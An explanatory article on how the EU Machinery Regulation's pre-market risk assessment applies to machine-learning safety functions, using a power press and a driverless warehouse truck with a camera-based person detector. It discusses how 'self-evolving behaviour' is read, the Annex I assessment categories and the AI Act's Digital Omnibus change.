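# Pre-market risk assessment of machine-learning functions in machinery: what it requires and how it can be checked

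## What a pre-market risk assessment is and why learned functions complicate it

A pre-market risk assessment is the procedure a manufacturer uses, before selling a machine, to work out how it could injure someone and what to do about it. The European Union requires this by law, and from 20 January 2027 the requirement will come from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive of 2006. The regulation covers machines ranging from lawnmowers and powered hand tools to robots and construction machinery. It also covers machines with a learned function, meaning a function whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Parts of the usual procedure depend on information that is not available for a learned function.

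### How EU product safety law works

Legislators in this field set goals and let manufacturers choose how to meet them. The goals, called the essential health and safety requirements (essential requirements for short), are binding and are listed in Annex III of the Regulation. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the first draft of the law, explains that this freedom gives manufacturers room to develop new designs.

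Some requirements apply only to certain machines. Rules on lifting people, for example, do not apply to a drill. The manufacturer uses the risk assessment to determine which requirements apply, designs the machine to meet them, and keeps the evidence in a technical file that authorities may ask to see. The European Union leaves this work to the manufacturer because the manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail. These duties apply when the machine goes on sale or into service. A separate directive covers how employers use the machine afterwards.

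The essential requirements are broad, so manufacturers commonly rely on standards, which contain concrete specifications and test methods. The European standards organisations write them, chiefly CEN and Cenelec for machinery. Once the European Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, the standard gives a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the requirements it covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer who doesn't follow one has to show that the machine satisfies the law. Roughly 800 harmonised standards for machinery existed when the Commission wrote its assessment, but there may be none for a new kind of machine.

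At the end, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the machine. The marking is usually the manufacturer's own statement, not a certificate from an authority. By the Commission's figures, manufacturers handled about 90% of machinery assessments without any outside body. The rest went to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before sale. Under the new law, outside assessment is compulsory for six categories of product, two of which involve machine learning, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the adopted text.

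### The five steps, tried on a metal press

Point 1 of Part B of Annex III sets out the risk assessment itself in five steps. A power press can serve as an example. It shapes sheet metal by driving an upper tool down onto a lower one, and a worker places each sheet by hand.

1. The manufacturer determines the limits of the machine, which include its intended use and any misuse that one can reasonably foresee. Here the intended use is that a trained worker feeds in sheets up to a stated thickness. Reaching in to straighten a crooked sheet while the tool is coming down is misuse, but it is predictable misuse, so the manufacturer has to count it in.
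2. The manufacturer identifies the hazards and the situations in which people meet them. Crushing between the tools is the obvious one. Noise, electric shock and flying metal also belong on the list.
3. The manufacturer estimates each risk from the severity of the possible injury and the probability that it will occur. A crushed hand is a permanent injury, and the worker's hand enters the danger zone with every sheet, perhaps several times a minute.
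4. The manufacturer evaluates the risk, which means deciding whether it needs reducing. This one plainly does.
5. The manufacturer removes the hazard or reduces the risk, in a fixed order of priority. Safe design comes first. A gap too narrow for a finger would do it, but then the worker could no longer load the press by hand. Protective devices come next, and warnings about whatever risk remains come last.

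Suppose the manufacturer chooses a light curtain, a row of infrared beams across the opening. When a hand breaks a beam, the control system stops the tool. The procedure is iterative, so the manufacturer then assesses the press again with the curtain fitted.

Much of the second round is arithmetic. Let *T* be the time between the first broken beam and the standstill of the tool, and *K* the speed of an approaching hand. The curtain has to stand at least *S* = *K* × *T* away from the tool, or the hand will arrive first. Safety engineers conventionally take *K* to be 2 metres per second. If the press needs 0.15 seconds to stop, *S* comes to 0.30 metres. (Widely spaced beams call for a supplement, since fingers can pass some way through before anything breaks a beam.)

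The stop that the curtain triggers is a safety function because it carries out a protective measure and its failure could increase a risk. An outside examiner can check each part of it. The examiner can time the stop, measure the distance, and ask the curtain's supplier how often its components fail. The wiring or the control program also contains an instruction that cuts the drive when a beam is broken, and the examiner can check that instruction against the requirement.

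### A safety function that comes from training

A realistic but invented example is a driverless truck that carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. A neural network, a kind of software that engineers train, processes each picture from the truck's forward-facing cameras. When its output indicates a person in the path, the control system applies the brakes. The network does the same job on the truck as the light curtain does on the press. Manufacturers of such trucks commonly use laser scanners for this, which stop the truck for any object inside a set zone. A camera network is attractive because it can distinguish a person from a pallet.

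The European Commission contrasts machine learning with ordinary programming, in which a programmer writes rules and the computer applies them to data to get an answer. In machine learning, the computer receives the data and the expected answers, and produces the rules itself. It can then apply those rules to new data.

For the truck, this begins with a large collection of warehouse pictures. People label each picture according to whether it shows a person in the truck's path. The network is a long calculation, made of multiplications, additions and other simple operations, that turns the brightness values of a picture into a score. The calculation contains adjustable numbers, often millions of them. At first these numbers are random and the scores are useless. A training program then runs the labelled pictures through the network, compares each score with the label, and shifts every adjustable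 number slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After many rounds, the network gets most of the training pictures right, and the engineers stop and keep the numbers as they are. The network with these numbers is called a trained model.

A network can memorise the answers to its training pictures without learning anything that applies to others, so good results on those pictures are weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Engineers therefore keep some labelled pictures out of training as test data. The share of these that the model gets wrong is an estimate of its error rate on new pictures of the same kind.

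Retraining means running the process again, usually with more data. The manufacturer might hear that the truck was slow to brake for people in dark raincoats, collect pictures of raincoats and retrain the model. This changes the numbers throughout the network, and most of those numbers affect most answers, so the new model may do better on raincoats but worse on something the old model handled well. Some systems keep adjusting their numbers after the sale. If the manufacturer instead fixes the numbers before the sale, the truck in the customer's warehouse will compute exactly what it computed in the factory.

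### The missing specification

The manufacturer of the truck can write down a requirement, for instance that the truck must brake for every person in its path. But a camera delivers a grid of brightness values, and nobody can write down a rule for which grids contain a person. The person may be crouching, half hidden by a rack, or carrying a box in front of their face. Because engineers can't program such a rule, they train the function on labelled pictures, which cover only the cases that somebody photographed.

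When people say that a learned function has no specification, they mean that no written statement gives the right output for each possible input. Its developers have a purpose and examples, but no such statement to check the finished product against.

Reading the software does not show an examiner how the network will behave. The code contains instructions to multiply and add, and the same code with different numbers could sort fruit. The numbers determine the behaviour, but no single one of the several million has a meaning that an examiner could compare with a requirement. When the truck fails to brake for someone, there may be no broken component or faulty line of code to repair, because the network can carry out its calculation correctly and still produce the wrong answer.

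Test results are a much weaker basis for predicting untested cases with a neural network than with a steel beam. Engineers determine a beam's strength by experiment rather than deriving it from first principles. A laboratory loads samples until they fail, and physics supports applying the results to the beam. If a beam carries one tonne and carries three, it will carry two. A neural network can give different answers for two pictures that look alike to a person, and correct answers on both give limited assurance about a third that resembles them.

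The learned function complicates some parts of the assessment more than others. The truck's brakes, forks and battery are ordinary machinery, and the five steps work for them as they do for the press. Step 3 is affected most, because it requires the probability of an injury, which depends on how often the network fails to detect a person. Component failure rates, which served for the light curtain, are little help in estimating that. Step 1 also becomes harder, because the truck's limits have to cover lighting, clothing, posture and anything else that can change how a person looks in an image, whereas the press's limits concern sheet thickness and who stands where.

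### Where the rule on learning machines came from

The European Commission took up this problem while reviewing the 2006 directive. In February 2020 it had reported that product safety law had gaps in its coverage of artificial intelligence and robotics. Its impact assessment of April 2021 listed five concerns: people working next to robots, networked machines, software updates after sale, machine learning, and driverless machines. On machine learning, the Commission worried that manufacturers might not be able to carry out a full risk assessment before sale. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on machinery products* (2021), published the same day as the impact assessment, repeats the point almost word for word.

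The European Commission raised two separate concerns. The first was that a machine that goes on learning after it is sold could come to operate in ways the designer did not consider in the original assessment. The second was that, with robots that move around close to people, the risks depend "almost entirely" on the safety of the AI program, including the quality of its image recognition. This concern applies from the day of sale, and as much to a network with fixed weights as to one that keeps learning. Some national market-surveillance authorities also complained that they had no right to see source code, though they would learn rather little about a learned function from it.

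The Commission was fairly open about how thin the evidence was. It had no accident data on emerging technologies in safety functions because hardly any such products had reached the market, and it believed that AI systems performing safety functions were not yet on sale. Consultants interviewed 98 stakeholders in 2019, most of whom reported no incidents with machines using AI or internet connections. Household robot owners who reported trouble to the public consultation described incidents such as a vacuum cleaner pushing a loudspeaker towards the edge of a staircase. The consultation drew 523 responses, which were divided on whether the directive should deal with the transparency of algorithms and datasets (27% said yes and 30% said no). Support was clearer for rules on software updates, at 41% against 26%. None of this measures how dangerous learned safety functions are. The case for acting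 rested on foresight, which is defensible for products that did not yet exist, but legislators had no record of failures on which to base the rule.

The Commission weighed four options:

- Option 0 was to do nothing and let standards develop as usual.
- Option 1 would have kept the directive as it stood, asked the standards organisations for new standards on emerging technologies, and clarified the official guide to the directive.
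- Option 2 would have tidied up the legal text and turned the directive into a regulation, without touching the safety requirements for products.
- Option 3 would have done the same tidying and also changed the safety requirements, with a specific duty for machine learning and compulsory outside assessment of high-risk machines.

Industry associations, trade unions and standards writers preferred to act through standards, arguing that the law should stay neutral between technologies. National authorities disagreed, arguing that standards will not properly develop a requirement unless the law states it. The Commission sided with the authorities. It observed that standards are a compromise among many parties and tend to deliver only the minimum the law requires, so their content depends mainly on the wording of the law. This is a reasonable argument for option 3, but it leaves open whether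 anyone knows how to write the standard that the law would require.

Option 3 set a severe requirement for machine learning. At the time of the initial assessment, it had to be technically feasible to foresee "all potential risks" over the machine's whole life cycle. The Commission's own explanation softened this, saying that the manufacturer must appropriately anticipate the consequences of learning "or somehow limit" them. The Commission also expected the change to bring manufacturers no additional cost. But if manufacturers may be unable to do a full assessment, as the original concern held, a duty to do one can hardly be free. The Commission argued more generally that diligent manufacturers already perform complete risk assessments, but nobody had yet had occasion to show this for learned safety functions.

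The Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the Commission's impact assessments before publication. In February 2021 it found too little evidence on the scale of the problems and asked the Commission to consider other ways of handling machine learning that might hamper innovation less while still ensuring safety. The Commission added fuller descriptions of its options, comparison tables and a passage on innovation, but no alternative for machine learning.

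### The "intended evolution" clause

The resulting duty appears in the same point of Annex III as the five steps. The assessment must include hazards that may arise during the machine's life and that are foreseeable, when it goes on sale, as an "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour. Recital 32, part of the explanatory preamble, links these risks to machines whose behaviour is meant to evolve so that they can work with varying levels of autonomy. It also extends the assessment to software updates that the manufacturer already foresees at the time of sale. The 2021 text covered all potential risks, whereas the final text covers only foreseeable ones, so a manufacturer could conceivably fulfil the duty.

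The word "intended" causes the first difficulty. Suppose the manufacturer designs the truck to keep learning so that it adapts to each customer's warehouse. In one warehouse, where everybody wears orange vests, the network gradually becomes worse at recognising visitors without them, which nobody intended. On a narrow reading, the clause covers only the evolution that the manufacturer planned, while on a wider reading it covers any foreseeable hazard that follows from the decision to let the truck learn. The wider reading fits the purpose of the law better, and the general duty to identify hazards in step 2 also supports it.

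The clause leaves "foreseeable" open in another way, because it does not specify how to foresee what a network will do after further training, how much testing is enough, or what failure rate is acceptable. Such gaps are normal in EU product law, and harmonised standards are supposed to fill them.

When a truck's network stays fixed after the sale, it is disputed whether the network has "self-evolving behaviour". If it does not, the clause adds nothing to the manufacturer's duties. The five steps still apply, including the third, which requires the manufacturer to estimate the probability that the truck will hit someone.

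## Deciding which rules apply to a learned function

The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour" affects more than the clause on intended evolution. The same words decide whether the manufacturer of the warehouse truck may assess its person detector alone or has to bring in a notified body. Since July 2026 they also help to decide which of the EU's requirements for artificial intelligence will reach the truck. A manufacturer can work through the decision as four questions:

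1. Is the product machinery, or something else that the Machinery Regulation covers?
2. Does the learned function serve safety?
3. Does it have self-evolving behaviour?
4. Does the manufacturer sell it separately or build it into a machine?

If the answer to question 1 is no, the Regulation does not apply to the product. If the answer to question 2 or 3 is no, the learning does not by itself make an outside examination compulsory, but the manufacturer must still carry out the ordinary risk assessment. The answer to question 4 determines who has to arrange the examination and how much of the machine it covers.

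### Machinery and safety functions

Article 3 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation essentially defines machinery as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, that is powered by something other than human or animal effort and put together for a specific application. The truck qualifies, and it would still qualify if the manufacturer delivered it without its application software, so nobody can avoid the rules by installing the trained model later. The Regulation excludes several groups of products, including cars with their own approval rules, aircraft, ships, military machines and machines built for temporary use in research laboratories. It covers software, even though software has no moving parts, when the software performs a safety function and is sold independently.

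Braking for a person is a safety function, like the light curtain's stop on the press, because it protects people and its failure could increase the risk to them. Other cases are less obvious, and UNM's *Guide pratique sur la notion d’IA* (2025), written by French experts on machinery standards, works through three of them:

- A robot arm picks loose parts out of a bin, and a neural network chooses where to grip. The network cannot alter the arm's range of movement, its speed or its acceleration. The guide classes this as a standard function and treats the robot's safety as if the network were not there.
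- A camera on a construction vehicle warns the driver, by light and sound, that someone is in the vehicle's path. The driver decides what to do. According to the guide, this is not a safety function.
- A camera watches the area around a saw blade, and the blade drops into the table when a hand comes near. This is a safety function, even if the saw has other protection as well.

The warning camera is the doubtful case, because a warning is a way of reducing risk and UNM concedes that a driver may come to rely on the camera and pay less attention. A missed warning then leaves people worse off than they would be without the camera, which is close to what the definition describes. Under the guide, the manufacturer should repeat the risk assessment and count the driver's reliance as foreseeable misuse. That is sensible, but it does not fully explain why the function falls outside the definition.

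The saw was a hypothetical example when the French experts wrote about it. They knew of no application where an AI system carried out a safety function that anyone had validated by proven methods.

### The two entries in Annex I

Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the products that need special assessment before sale. A notified body always takes part in assessing Part A products, and the manufacturer can choose between three procedures: type-examination of the design, approval of its full quality assurance system, or verification of each individual machine. The manufacturer may assess Part B products alone if it follows harmonised standards that are specific to the product and cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body. The manufacturer assesses products outside Annex I alone.

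Most entries in Part A are familiar mechanical products, such as vehicle servicing lifts. The two that concern learning are these:

- Point 5 covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions.
- Point 6 covers machinery with embedded systems of the same description, if nobody has placed those systems on the market independently. It applies "in respect only of those systems".

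If the truck's manufacturer trains its own detector and builds it in, point 6 applies, and the notified body examines the detection system but not the forks or the battery. If the manufacturer buys a finished detector, point 5 puts the duty on the supplier. Under Recital 54, the truck doesn't need a second certification merely because it contains the detector. The truck's manufacturer still has to assess how the detector works with the brakes, because a detector that performed well on its supplier's test vehicle may sit too low or respond too late on a heavier truck.

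Under Article 6(7), a category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent potential risk and meets at least one of four conditions. Two of these depend on a record of accidents or of manufacturers misapplying standards, and learned safety functions had no such record. The third is a lack of harmonised standards. The fourth, in point (d), is "a degree of uncertainty in the existing risk assessment methods" for new machinery or technologies. Point (d) fits learned functions best. It is an unusual reason for a legal duty because it concerns the assessment methods and would hold even if the machines turned out to be quite safe.

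The listing therefore need not be permanent. The Commission can move a category from Part A to Part B, and could do so for learned functions if standards appeared and the methods became dependable. A contractor is already analysing accident data on high-risk machinery for the Commission. When the contractor reported to the member states and industry in April 2026, some participants asked whether the study would lead to changes in Annex I, according to draft minutes in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The Commission replied that any amendment would go through the usual consultation.

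### Does a fixed model count as "self-evolving"?

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning in use. On a broad reading, it also covers a model that the manufacturer trained before sale and then fixed. The choice of reading matters a great deal because most models are fixed. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, says that only a small subset of AI applications keep updating their parameters during operation.

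The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* takes the broad view. The institute's certification arm is a notified body, so its opinion matters in practice. The institute notes that no official definition exists and uses a working one, which covers software that uses machine learning and operates on generalisations derived from data, whether it is trained before or during operation. This definition clearly covers the truck's detector.

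UNM reaches much the same conclusion in a different way. Its guide takes AI in the Machinery Regulation to mean the part of a control system that runs a previously trained model. The French experts even say that a system never trains and works at the same time. That is too strict as a description of the technology, since a machine can switch between training and working many times a day, but it shows that they regard the fixed model as the normal case.

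The narrow reading has support in the wording. "Evolving" ordinarily means changing, and a fixed model does not change. If every trained model were self-evolving, the legislators could have written only "using machine learning approaches". Several other passages make sense only for machines that learn in use. For example, Annex III has rules for a machine's "learning phase", and recital 12 describes machines that can learn to perform new actions.

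Recital 55 does not clearly settle whether a fixed model needs outside assessment. It excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A fixed model can no longer learn, so it seems to meet the first half of this description, but it does not obviously meet the second, since nobody programmed it to recognise a person. Gorenflos López (2025), in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a presentation for the German engineering association VDMA, treats the recital as marking out two extremes: software that cannot learn and executes certain automated functions, and software that can learn and whose functions have no finite definition. All sorts of gradations are conceivable in between. Gorenflos López suggests, with a question mark, that official guidance will clarify this.

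The main support for the broad reading comes from the reasons for the listing. Recital 54 names "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" as the characteristics that make these systems risky. A fixed person detector is as data-dependent and opaque as one that keeps learning. When the Commission first proposed the law, it raised a concern about image recognition in mobile robots, and that concern also applied from the day of sale.

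Section 1.2.1 of Annex III also counts against the narrow reading. It forbids changes to settings or rules that the machine itself generates, including during a learning phase, where such changes could lead to a hazardous situation. A manufacturer who wanted the person detector to keep learning in the customer's warehouse would have to show that no update could make it worse at detecting people, and few could do that at present. On the narrow reading, points 5 and 6 would therefore require outside examination almost exclusively for products that another part of the same law keeps off the market. This is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write rules for products that don't exist yet, but it makes the narrow reading hard to reconcile with the inclusion of these points in a list of only six categories.

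The drafting history does little to clarify the wording. Agence Europe's *MEPs tighten control conditions on AI-driven machines* reports that, after a European Parliament committee voted on the text on 3 May 2022, its rapporteur spoke of "AI systems with self-determining and evolving behaviour". That phrase is no clearer than the one that became law.

The broad reading of Annex I seems better, mainly because the stated reasons for the listing apply in full to fixed models. The redundancy of the wording is still a serious point against it, and a court could decide otherwise. The Danish institute and Intertek both sell services to manufacturers who need this kind of assessment. UNM's group, which included manufacturers, the French labour ministry and safety institutes, has less of a stake in selling such services.

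Under the narrow reading, the rules for a fixed detector would depend oddly on who sells it. Point 15 of Part B lists protective devices that detect the presence of persons, so a supplier who sold the detector separately would need a notified body unless suitable harmonised standards covered it. But driverless trucks are not in Annex I. A truck manufacturer who trained the same detector in-house and built it in could therefore assess it alone, which is why the dispute matters most for embedded systems like this one.

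For a function that stops a truck from hitting people, a manufacturer who has to decide now would be safer planning for the examination. An unnecessary examination would waste money and time, but if the manufacturer skips one that later proves compulsory, authorities can order the trucks off the market.

### What official guidance exists

The Commission is preparing a guide to the Machinery Regulation, but the chapter on AI safety functions, where this question would most naturally be settled, has not yet been agreed. IBF Solutions, a supplier of safety software, describes progress as of 11 November 2026 in its running account, *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. An editorial group first met in January 2025 and divided the work among five subgroups, one of which deals with AI safety functions and software as a safety component. In October 2026 the group reported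 that its drafts on AI safety functions still needed coordination and did not have its full approval.

Four other chapters have been published, which the Commission's expert group on machinery approved on 5 November 2026 as a temporary and partial publication. They cover protection against corruption of software and control systems, seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. The chapter on control systems explains the requirements on outside interference and software logs but does not cover the rules on learning. The Commission still expected to publish the full guide before the end of 2026 but had not given a date.

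Even a finished chapter would not settle what "self-evolving" means, because courts would follow the text of the law whatever the guide suggested. Member states made this point about the guide at the April meeting, in a discussion about seat belts. At the same meeting, the European Commission confirmed that the guide is purely supportive and not binding.

The meeting did clarify that a certificate already issued under the 2006 directive remains valid until it expires, but that the product must also meet any new requirements that apply to it. Where those requirements concern AI, the manufacturer can obtain a supplementary certificate limited to AI safety, without having everything else re-examined.

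### The AI Act and the change of July 2026

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets general rules for artificial intelligence in the EU, also concerns learned safety functions. It places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if two conditions hold. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by certain listed EU laws, or be such a product itself. Second, the listed law must require a third party to assess the product.

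The list is in Annex I of the AI Act, not Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, and has two sections. For products in Section A, the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product's own law. For products in Section B, most of the AI Act does not apply, and legislators are supposed to write corresponding requirements into the product's own law. Machinery was originally in Section A, so a manufacturer of a learned safety function faced two sets of rules.

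*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to Section B. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include this change. It came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note by KAN, a German occupational safety body that works on standards.

The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI systems to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. It does this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within two months. The additions must reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including those on data, and also its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

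In the meantime, a manufacturer may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act. A high-risk system that complies with them is presumed to conform with the requirements of Annex III "as regards high-risk AI systems". This presumption may cover little for now, because most of those requirements will enter Annex III only with the delegated act. The AI Act's standards are also late, which was one of the legislators' reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

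The two conditions of Article 6(1) stay in force for machinery because they determine which systems the new requirements will cover. The UK government analysed them for Northern Ireland, where the Machinery Regulation also applies, in a memorandum reproduced in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). On its analysis, a product meets the third-party assessment condition if it appears anywhere in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, even if it is in Part B and its manufacturer avoids using a notified body by following standards. A product outside Annex I cannot be high-risk. The government expects relatively few machines to qualify at present.

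For the truck, two duties therefore depend on whether "self-evolving" covers its fixed detector. If it does, the detector falls under point 6, needs a notified body, and will also have to meet the new AI requirements. If not, the truck is outside Annex I and neither duty applies.

The main dates are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 June 2023 | The EU publishes the Machinery Regulation |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
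| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI, without the change for machinery |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and Council sign Regulation 2026/1744 |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes it in the Official Journal |
| 27 July 2026 | It enters into force |
| 5 November 2026 | The expert group approves four chapters of the guide, none on AI safety functions |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation begins to apply |
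| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the new AI requirements in Annex III to apply |

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Some documents still give 14 January, the date first printed in the Regulation, which was corrected in July 2023.

### Two meanings of "safety component"

The AI Act and the machinery law define "safety component" differently. Regulation 2026/1744 amended the AI Act's definition, which had been too vague for companies to apply with confidence, but did not align it with the machinery law's definition.

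| | Machinery Regulation | AI Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Its design or intended purpose is to fulfil a safety function | It fulfils a safety function, *or* its failure endangers health and safety |
| Sale | Somebody must place it on the market independently | Irrelevant |
| What failure endangers | Persons | Persons or property |
| Need for the machine to work | The machine can function without it, or with a normal component in its place | Irrelevant |

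A person detector that the truck's manufacturer trains and builds into the truck is therefore a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation, where it is an embedded system under point 6. The word "or" in the AI Act's definition has a larger effect, because it brings in components that have no protective purpose but whose failure could hurt someone.

The amendment also specifies that, for the AI Act, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. Recital 7 explains that systems used solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience have no such purpose. The UK memorandum concludes that products with only these functions are not high-risk. This goes a little too far, because the definition of a safety component also covers components whose malfunction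 would endanger people. Suppose a network controls the stroke of a hand-loaded metal press purely to raise output. Such presses are in Part B, and if a malfunction of the network could bring the tool down on a hand, the network seems to be a safety component whatever its maker intended.

### The trade unions' objection

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue against the change on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes in time, but there is no record that the driver or a safety representative could use to find out what went wrong. Ståhl and Romani argue that the AI Act has binding rules on such matters and the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent, so the move to Section B leaves workers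 without AI-specific protection until August 2028. In their view, standards cannot fill the gap because they can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. They also fear that narrowing the definition of "safety component" further could remove AI-supported braking from the high-risk class.

The usual reply is that two overlapping laws would have meant duplicate work. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need one conformity assessment for the AI component and another for the complete machine. According to the article, legislators are reorganising the obligations rather than removing them, and the existing essential requirements apply in full in the meantime. In discussions with the UK government, businesses in Northern Ireland complained mainly about the complexity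 of complying with both laws.

The gap of some eighteen months after January 2027 comes from a postponement, not from the change of section, which weakens the unions' point about timing. Regulation 2026/1744 also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for all AI in products, from August 2027 to August 2028. Even if machinery had stayed in Section A, those rules would not have applied before 2 August 2028. During the gap, section 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation still requires data on safety-related decisions to be recorded and kept for a year, for machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy. The data serve only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority asks, which would not help the forklift driver. Whether a fixed model is covered again depends on the meaning of "self-evolving".

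The unions' argument is stronger on what happens if the Commission is late or leaves something out. Under Section A, the AI Act's requirements would have applied from the set date without further action. Under Section B, nothing new applies until the Commission adopts a delegated act, whose content is still unknown. EUROGIP itself says that the effectiveness of the new arrangement will depend on that content. The unions also have a fair point that the AI Act already let manufacturers fold its requirements into their existing procedures, and the recitals of Regulation 2026/1744 list the articles that allow this. It is hard to tell how much duplication the move saves. The Commission made no separate impact assessment for the omnibus, and the analysis it did publish accompanied a proposal that did not yet include the machinery change.

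### Four functions classified

The truck's person detector is machinery equipment with a clear safety function. Under the broad reading it falls under point 6 if the manufacturer builds it in, and under point 5 if a supplier sells it separately. Either way a notified body has to examine it, and the AI requirements due by August 2028 will apply.

A route optimiser uses past traffic in the warehouse to choose the quickest path for each truck. When it performs badly, pallets arrive late. Like the network that chooses the bin-picking robot's grip, it has no safety function as long as the detector, the brakes and the speed limit work independently of it. The manufacturer has to show this independence in the risk assessment. If the layout relied on the optimiser to keep trucks out of a pedestrian aisle, the optimiser would have a safety function and Part A would become relevant.

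Predictive maintenance is harder to classify. A tool might estimate a truck's brake wear from sensor data and suggest when to replace the pads. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* counts predictive maintenance among the applications affected by its broad interpretation of self-evolving behaviour, but Part A also requires a safety function. If mechanics inspect the brakes at fixed intervals anyway, the tool saves money but doesn't protect anyone. If the manufacturer drops the fixed inspections and relies on the tool's warnings, a missed warning can leave a truck with worn brakes, and the tool has arguably taken over a protective measure. Whether Part A covers the software can therefore depend on the maintenance manual. If sold separately without a safety function, the software would not be a product under the Machinery Regulation.

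The last case is a gripper on a robot arm that adjusts its hold after every attempt in the customer's warehouse. It is self-evolving on any reading, but its purpose is to move goods, so it normally has no safety function and its learning does not require a notified body. The manufacturer must instead address the learning in the risk assessment. The clause on intended evolution applies in full, and under section 1.2.1 the gripper must not drop or throw what it holds, or learn a hazardous setting. A dropped load could injure someone, which probably makes the learned control a safety component under the AI Act, but the control is not high-risk unless the machine appears in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation. If the same control also limited the gripping force to protect a worker's fingers, it would have a safety function, and Part A would apply even on the narrow reading.

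## Setting the limits, finding the hazards and fixing a target

Once the manufacturer knows which rules apply, the risk assessment begins by setting the machine's limits. For a learned function, these limits also determine which images the engineers collect, what they test, and how often people will depend on the function.

### Operating limits for the truck

Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation defines intended use as use in accordance with the instructions, and reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that is not intended in the instructions but may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Section 1.2.1 also requires the risk assessment to establish the limits of the safety functions themselves. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the description of the conditions in which a learned function has to work.

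A manufacturer might write the truck's operating limits like this (the values are invented):

| Aspect | Limit |
|---|---|
| People | Anyone on the warehouse floor, including visitors and wheelchair users |
| Postures | Walking, standing, crouching, kneeling or lying, with up to half the body hidden |
| Clothing | Any, with or without a high-visibility vest, including people carrying boxes |
| Lighting | 50 to 2,000 lux, including low sun through an open loading door |
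| Surfaces | Level concrete, dry or wet, including reflections from puddles |
| Speed | Up to 1.5 metres per second |
| Demands | On average no more than two an hour for each truck |
| Foreseeable misuse | Riding on the forks, stepping out to test the brakes, stacking pallets at a crossing, covering a camera |

The manufacturer can build some of these limits into the truck. The control system can cap the speed, and a light sensor can stop the truck when the aisle is too dark. Other limits depend on the customer. The manual may require everyone to wear a vest, but some visitors will predictably forget, so the manufacturer still has to assess the risk to people without vests.

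The speed limit also has to be low enough for the truck to stop within the detector's range. Suppose the truck travels at *v* = 1.5 metres per second, the camera and computer take *t* = 0.5 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the truck at *a* = 1 metre per second squared, gently enough to keep the pallet in place. The truck then needs *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), or about 1.9 metres, to stop. At that speed, no detector can prevent a collision with someone who steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead. The manufacturer has to address that case another way, for example by lowering the speed at blind corners.

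The Regulation restricts how narrowly a manufacturer can set the limits concerning people. Under section 3.3.3, autonomous mobile machinery must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, or carry devices that detect any human, domestic animal or other obstacle nearby that could create a risk. Some machines will need both. The truck shares its aisles with pedestrians, so it needs the detection devices. A network that recognises only standing adults would not be enough, nor would one that recognises only people if a dropped crate could tip the truck's load onto someone. This is a good reason to keep a laser scanner alongside the camera.

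### The "defined task and movement space"

Section 1.2.1 adds a rule for machines with self-evolving behaviour that are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not cause them to perform actions beyond their "defined task and movement space". This rule is narrower than the operating limits because it concerns what the machine does, not the conditions around it. The truck's task is to carry pallets between named stations, and its movement space is the mapped aisles, with a maximum speed and fork height.

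An ordinary program can enforce these limits by checking every movement command against the map and the maximum values. The check works even if a learned function produced the command. But it gives pedestrians little protection, because a truck can stay in a permitted aisle at a permitted speed and still run into somebody.

The manufacturer can't rely on a human supervisor to notice people whom the detector misses. Section 3.2.4 requires autonomous mobile machinery to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. But under section 3.3, the control system must still perform the safety functions by itself.

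### Robots whose tasks are not fixed in advance

Some newer robots use a general-purpose model that turns a spoken or written instruction and a camera image into movements. The owner can ask for tasks the manufacturer never considered. This is hard to reconcile with a law that defines machinery as an assembly joined together "for a specific application".

Listing a few tasks in the instructions, such as carrying boxes and clearing tables, helps only if something in the robot enforces the list. If the robot can cook, owners will predictably ask it to cook, and Section 1.1.2 requires the manufacturer to design the machine to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk.

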